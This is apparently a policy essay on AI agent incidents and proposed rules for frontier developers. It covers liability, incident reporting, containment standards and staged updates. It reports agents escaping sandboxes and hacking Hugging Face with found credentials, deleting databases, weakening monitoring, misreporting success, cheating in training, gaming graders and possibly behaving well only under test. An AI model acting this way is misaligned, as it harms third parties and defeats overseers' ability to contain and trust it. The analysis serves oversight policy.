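The day after the White House meeting, Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He compared agents to other products and argued that the makers of a recklessly made agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. No published agent mishap had done either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and was discussing safety legislation with members of both parties.

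Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes Hawley as pressing for strict developer liability. That goes beyond the bill Hawley had announced the day before, which required proof of recklessness. The law professor Paul Ohm did ask Congress to make developers strictly liable. He also thought some companies could already be held to account under state tort law and the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

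Other witnesses focused more on what outsiders can find out. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, called for more public disclosure about frontier models' capabilities and about incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommended placing evaluators inside companies while those companies develop and use models internally. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve the reasoning that agents write as they work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had relied on such records.

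The senators' views on regulation did not split strictly by party. Two Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China, but a third, Ashley Moody, asked about laws on sharing information and reporting incidents. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal promoted the year-old plan for testing by the Department of Energy.

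### How much did the incidents cause?

The timing suggests that the break-in influenced policymakers. Customers' agents had deleted databases for nine months without prompting a bill recognisably aimed at frontier developers, but one appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its sponsors presented it as a response to the attack, and the Stop Rogue AI Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill were also direct responses to hacking by agents. The White House's demand for disclosure is the clearest case of cause and effect, because it came within hours of Anthropic's announcement and addressed the same problem.

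KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Wiener and two fellow state lawmakers, from New York and Illinois, called the break-in a "warning shot" and urged developers to agree on a safety pact. OpenAI has also called for a tougher SB 53, only a year after opposing the law.

Most of the ideas were older than the break-in, though. In 2024 Wiener had tried to make unrequested actions reportable, and in 2025, when the main worry was chatbots, Hawley had proposed developer liability and federal testing. Warner cited an incident that had played no part in the drafting of his bill. Even the AI Kill Switch Act probably drew on earlier work, because two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. Politicians seem to have used the break-in to promote solutions they already favoured, much as an oil law that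 had been stuck in Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

It is harder to tell what prompted the later proposals. By the time the CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts appeared, the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and an election campaign had made AI a larger political issue. The provisions on harm to third parties closely match what happened to Hugging Face. The limits on how fast capabilities grow better match the executives' warnings, and a legislator worried by those warnings could have proposed such limits even if no agent had left its test environment.

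## Do agent mishaps justify regulating frontier developers?

Legislators who cite agent mishaps as a reason to regulate frontier developers rely on four premises, though they rarely state them all:

1. Mishaps stem partly from the model, not only from the access it has.
2. The same tendencies could cause far greater harm in more capable agents.
3. Lawsuits, contracts and deployment rules will not correct those tendencies in time.
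4. Frontier rules would.

The argument depends on all four. For example, someone could accept that models have dangerous tendencies and still think customers and courts will force developers to fix them.

### Is the problem the model or its access?

Many security specialists blame the access that agents are given. According to *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, the core failure at PocketOS lay in human design choices such as excessive access and fragile backups. Guillaume Ross, one of the firm's experts, compares a written rule for an agent to telling employees never to do something, since the instruction alone doesn't make the act impossible in either case.

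An agent's access to a database explains how it could delete the data, but not why it tried. The best evidence that the model contributed comes from cases where an agent acted against a clear instruction, and there are fewer of these than headlines suggest. Replit's agent deleted a database it had been told to leave alone, and OpenAI's Operator bought eggs when its user had only asked it to search. But the rule the PocketOS agent quoted covered only git commands, and Anthropic's instruction to the model behind the false murder tip did not clearly forbid what the model did.

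In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for less famous examples in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. In 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset, the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission, either flagrantly or with serious consequences. In 1.8%, it misrepresented its success to a similar degree. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

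However, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1% in sessions from Transluce's own staff. The staff may have used different models, set easier tasks or supervised their agents better. Zhang's data cannot separate these explanations, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Still, such a large gap suggests that severe misbehaviour depends heavily on circumstances.

An experiment by OpenAI also suggests that whoever builds the product around a model can prevent a great deal of harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test from which its agents had escaped. When OpenAI added the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold.

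But OpenAI traced part of the tendency to training, which no customer could have corrected. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models in the break-in.

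The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later admitted that the models were also at fault. This admission deserves some weight because the company had a commercial reason to keep blaming the configuration.

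The model is therefore part of the cause, which is enough to make the premise true. How much it contributes is unknown and probably varies a lot from one mishap to the next.

### Would more capable agents do more harm?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in its previous rating (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

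This strongly supports the second premise, because limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

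In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Anthropic also concedes in its risk report that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The main reason for optimism is that training may improve faster than the danger grows. Of the three models in Anthropic's first disclosure, only the newest stopped when it realised its target was real. Britain's AI Security Institute also saw newer models behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have learned to behave better, or they may have noticed they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside a test.

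Bad training can clearly carry over to new situations, though it is hard to establish whether good training does. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits. The model that it later trained on 80 flawed exercises attacked simulated systems and was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader.

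Anthropic also found that exercises designed to teach good behaviour could substantially reduce cheating. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks developers report.

### Do small mishaps predict disasters?

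Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. BP took declining injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were safe, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The rate of slips and falls was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion because the two had different causes.

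If a shop's AI agent misreads a column and refunds the wrong customers, the mistake shows that the agent is unreliable. More capable models will probably read columns better, so this kind of mishap gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

The PocketOS deletion is more worrying. The agent hit an obstacle, searched for a credential that nobody had given it, and used the one it found. OpenAI's agents did much the same on a larger scale when they used credentials found online to enter Hugging Face. An agent that is better at finding credentials can do more damage in the same way. However, the resemblance does not prove a common cause, and the PocketOS agent was trying to fix a fault rather than to cheat.

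Events at OpenAI are the best evidence that a small mishap can precede a larger one. On 8 May an agent could not open some links in a spreadsheet task, so it tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking an internal service. Four days later another agent left a note on that service asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. If someone had taken the failed attempt seriously, they could have stopped the later incidents.

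Such a pattern is easy to see in hindsight, and most small failures lead nowhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no further case as severe as its four known break-ins. Many of those agents had no internet access and so could not have broken into anything, but the result still suggests that serious cases are rare. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned in the summer that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and the British institute have since reported similar events, which weakens that caution somewhat.

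Mishaps of this kind show that AI agents have a dangerous tendency, but nobody can reliably calculate, from them or by any other means, how likely it is to end in disaster.

### Can courts and customers correct the problem in time?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law is sufficient. Roll Call reports that law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, although Ohm also wants Congress to make developers strictly liable. Porcaro argues that large financial penalties could encourage better safeguards than voluntary meetings do.

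Relying on lawsuits requires somebody to discover the harm. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest known break-in, and a victim who has not noticed an intrusion cannot sue over it. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a developer that expects to be caught eventually, but the threat is weaker if many cases are never discovered.

Customers can also punish a developer by leaving. Cursor, for example, lets its users choose among several companies' models. A business that distrusts one after a deletion can switch in minutes, which gives developers a strong reason to reduce such errors. But the business needs to know which model is safer, and it cannot learn that from Zhang's figures. Switching also does little about a fault found in every supplier's models, and OpenAI says that the kind of cheating behind the break-in is present in all current frontier language models. People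 affected by an agent they don't use cannot switch at all, as with the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip.

Lawsuits are also slow. Delta's case over the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage was still unresolved two years later, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period. State officials can act sooner. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

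The best evidence against the third premise is that developers have corrected some problems without a legal order. In April, three months before its first disclosure, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month to fix them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits that this security work overlooked its tests, especially those in other companies' environments. Its agents harmed strangers during those tests, and the strangers had no way to demand improvements.

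None of these remedies would be adequate after a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and compensation cannot bring back the dead. No mishap so far has come close to a catastrophe, so this part of the case for frontier rules rests on predictions about future models.

### Which duties would have made a difference?

Even if courts and customers are too slow, a rule for frontier developers is worth having only if it works. The table shows estimates of how four common proposals would have affected four incidents.

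| Duty | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's four break-ins | False murder tip | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and near misses | Might have prevented it | Might have exposed some of them sooner | Police might have known about six days sooner | No effect |
| Outside testing | Uncertain | Uncertain, since they happened in an outside company's test | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
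| Containment standards | Would probably have prevented it | Would almost certainly have prevented them | Only if the standards covered work on live websites | No effect |
| Approval before release | No effect on a model never meant for release | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Possible, but doubtful |

*Incident reporting* would have helped most before the break-in. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' message board was. If the law had required a report on every escape, senior staff and lawyers would probably have looked at these warnings earlier. No existing American law would have required such a report.

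Reports can also warn other developers. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a confidential system for pilots to report near misses. AI developers are in a similar position, since Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI's public announcement. A warning about the escapes in May might have started that search almost two months earlier.

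Reporting is less useful when the developer doesn't know what its agent has done. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, so a 72-hour deadline for telling victims would have saved six days. But Anthropic had taken ten weeks to discover the tip because nobody had looked, and only a duty to monitor agents would have shortened that delay.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a voluntary outside assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ended in mid-March, almost two months before OpenAI's agent first attacked the internal service. Occasional inspections can easily miss problems that develop within weeks.

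Voluntary testers also depend on the company's permission. OpenAI asked its outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the warnings in May and June. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators, such as METR's, lasting access similar to its employees'. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Those are good reasons to prefer inspectors with legal powers.

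Cotra argues that inspectors would have no clear standard to apply, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control. It may therefore be too early to talk of "auditing" or "verifying" developers' safety. On this view, a law should first require developers to publish their evidence, which would help researchers work out a good standard.

Testing can cause harm too. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. While the British institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to push malicious code on a real developer. A law that required more tests but set no rules for containing them could lead to more break-ins.

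*Containment standards* match the incidents best. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Checking before each test that the agents could not reach the internet would almost certainly have revealed the open connection. Such a check could have missed the flaws through which OpenAI's agents escaped, because nobody knew about them. But a rule could also have required OpenAI to keep its tests closed after the first escape until an independent reviewer had examined the fixes. OpenAI reopened the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service.

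A government would have to update such standards often. During the July attack, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A standard that called for monitoring but not for protecting the monitoring tool would already be out of date.

*Approval before release* is the most demanding duty and fits these incidents worst. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, which deleted PocketOS's data, had been released, but to prevent the deletion an official would have had to notice a rare error that depended on a particular token and host. Supporters of approval mostly want to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so these incidents do not refute their case, but they need other evidence to support it.

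### Rules for whoever runs the agent

The main alternative is to set security standards for operators and tool builders. IANS recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, keeping backups where no agent can reach them, and basing approval requirements on how much damage an action could do. An approval rule based on the type of task would have missed the deletion at PocketOS, which happened during a routine task. Separate backups would have limited the loss there and at DataTalks.Club, whichever model the agent used.

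Axios reports that federal civilian agencies would apply the Stop Rogue AI Act's standards. But the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations. Small businesses are the least likely to have security staff, and they might never read them. Standards for tool builders could help these businesses more, because a safe default in one product protects every customer who leaves it on.

Binding rules for everyone who runs an agent would also cover developers that run their own. They would have covered OpenAI, which was both the model maker and the operator when its agents attacked Hugging Face. This is a serious objection to frontier rules, because the duty with the best record in the table concerns how to run agents safely.

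A frontier developer differs from an ordinary operator in that it runs models that nobody outside has examined, sometimes with their safeguards switched off, and runs far more of them. But other organisations do some of these things too. The British institute tests models without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic's partner, Irregular, built the environment that was open to the internet. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would not directly bind either organisation. It may be better to impose containment duties on anyone who carries out a particular activity, such as running a highly capable agent without its safeguards against hacking.

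Developers would still need a separate duty to repair flawed training. Operators and testers can contain a model that has learned to cheat, but only its developer can find and remove the training exercises that rewarded the cheating.

### Would frontier rules protect the largest companies?

Critics worry that large developers will shape the rules to suit themselves. An inspection team that costs $20 million a year would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with large revenues. A containment rule based on activity rather than revenue would be harder on small companies. If it drove specialist testers out of business, the largest developers might end up testing their own systems.

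A large company can also benefit from a weak rule that replaces stricter ones. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to some congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said in defence that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals might look like as a bill.

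Mowshowitz objected that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Critics also thought the draft would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but he pointed out that when regulation was unpopular, Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

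That record suggests a company's support for a bill is poor evidence for or against it. Legislators can learn more by asking whether the bill would bind the company that proposed it and which existing laws it would cancel.

### Customers' agents and developers' agents

Mishaps with customers' agents make a much weaker case for frontier rules than mishaps with agents that developers run themselves. PocketOS could have limited its agent's access, kept better backups, or changed suppliers. Three of the four duties in the table would probably not have helped it, and the fourth might easily have failed. Better models would still help such businesses, but cheaper and more certain protection is already available to them.

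Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no comparable choices. A legal duty on developers to contain agents, monitor them and report escapes would have directly addressed their problem. On present evidence, the losses are small enough to justify only a limited burden on developers, but checking that a test is sealed is not very burdensome.

### When one update causes thousands of mishaps

A faulty model update is harder to classify, because the developer causes the harm but its customers suffer it. Suppose a developer replaces the model behind 5,000 shops' refund agents overnight. The new version mistakes parcels awaiting collection for parcels the shops never sent. The agents refund an average of $9,000 per shop, or $45 million in total, before anyone stops them.

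Nobody had changed the agents' permissions, so the update must have caused the errors, though refund limits would have reduced their cost. The errors are evidence that the model is unreliable, not that it will one day escape its maker's control. They do show how errors that are minor in one shop can add up to a large loss when thousands of businesses depend on the same model.

The shops could probably get the fault fixed quickly without a regulator. Thousands of complaints would reach the maker within hours, and it could restore the old version to keep its customers. But a contract that caps compensation at a year's fees could leave most of the loss with the shops, and few of them would go to court over $9,000.

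Approval before release would be a clumsy way to prevent this, because an official who tests models for help with weapons or hacking is unlikely to check how they read a shop's delivery records. Requiring makers to release updates in stages would be more useful. If the maker had begun with 1% of the shops, only 50 would have issued wrong refunds, at a cost of $450,000. Regulation could also require makers to give notice of a change and let customers keep the old version for a while.

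Operators could also limit such losses themselves. A daily limit of $2,000 on each agent's refunds would have capped the 5,000 shops' total losses at $10 million if they had noticed the problem within a day. Combined with the staged release, it would have capped them at $100,000.

The damage a model update can do is a good reason to regulate model makers, but the danger depends on how many customers use the model, not how advanced it is. An update to a cheap, simple model that runs refunds for 5,000 shops could do this damage, while an update to a frontier research model with no customers could not. A law on updates should therefore apply to makers that many businesses depend on. A threshold based on computing power, like those in California and New York, would miss some of the makers whose updates pose the most danger.
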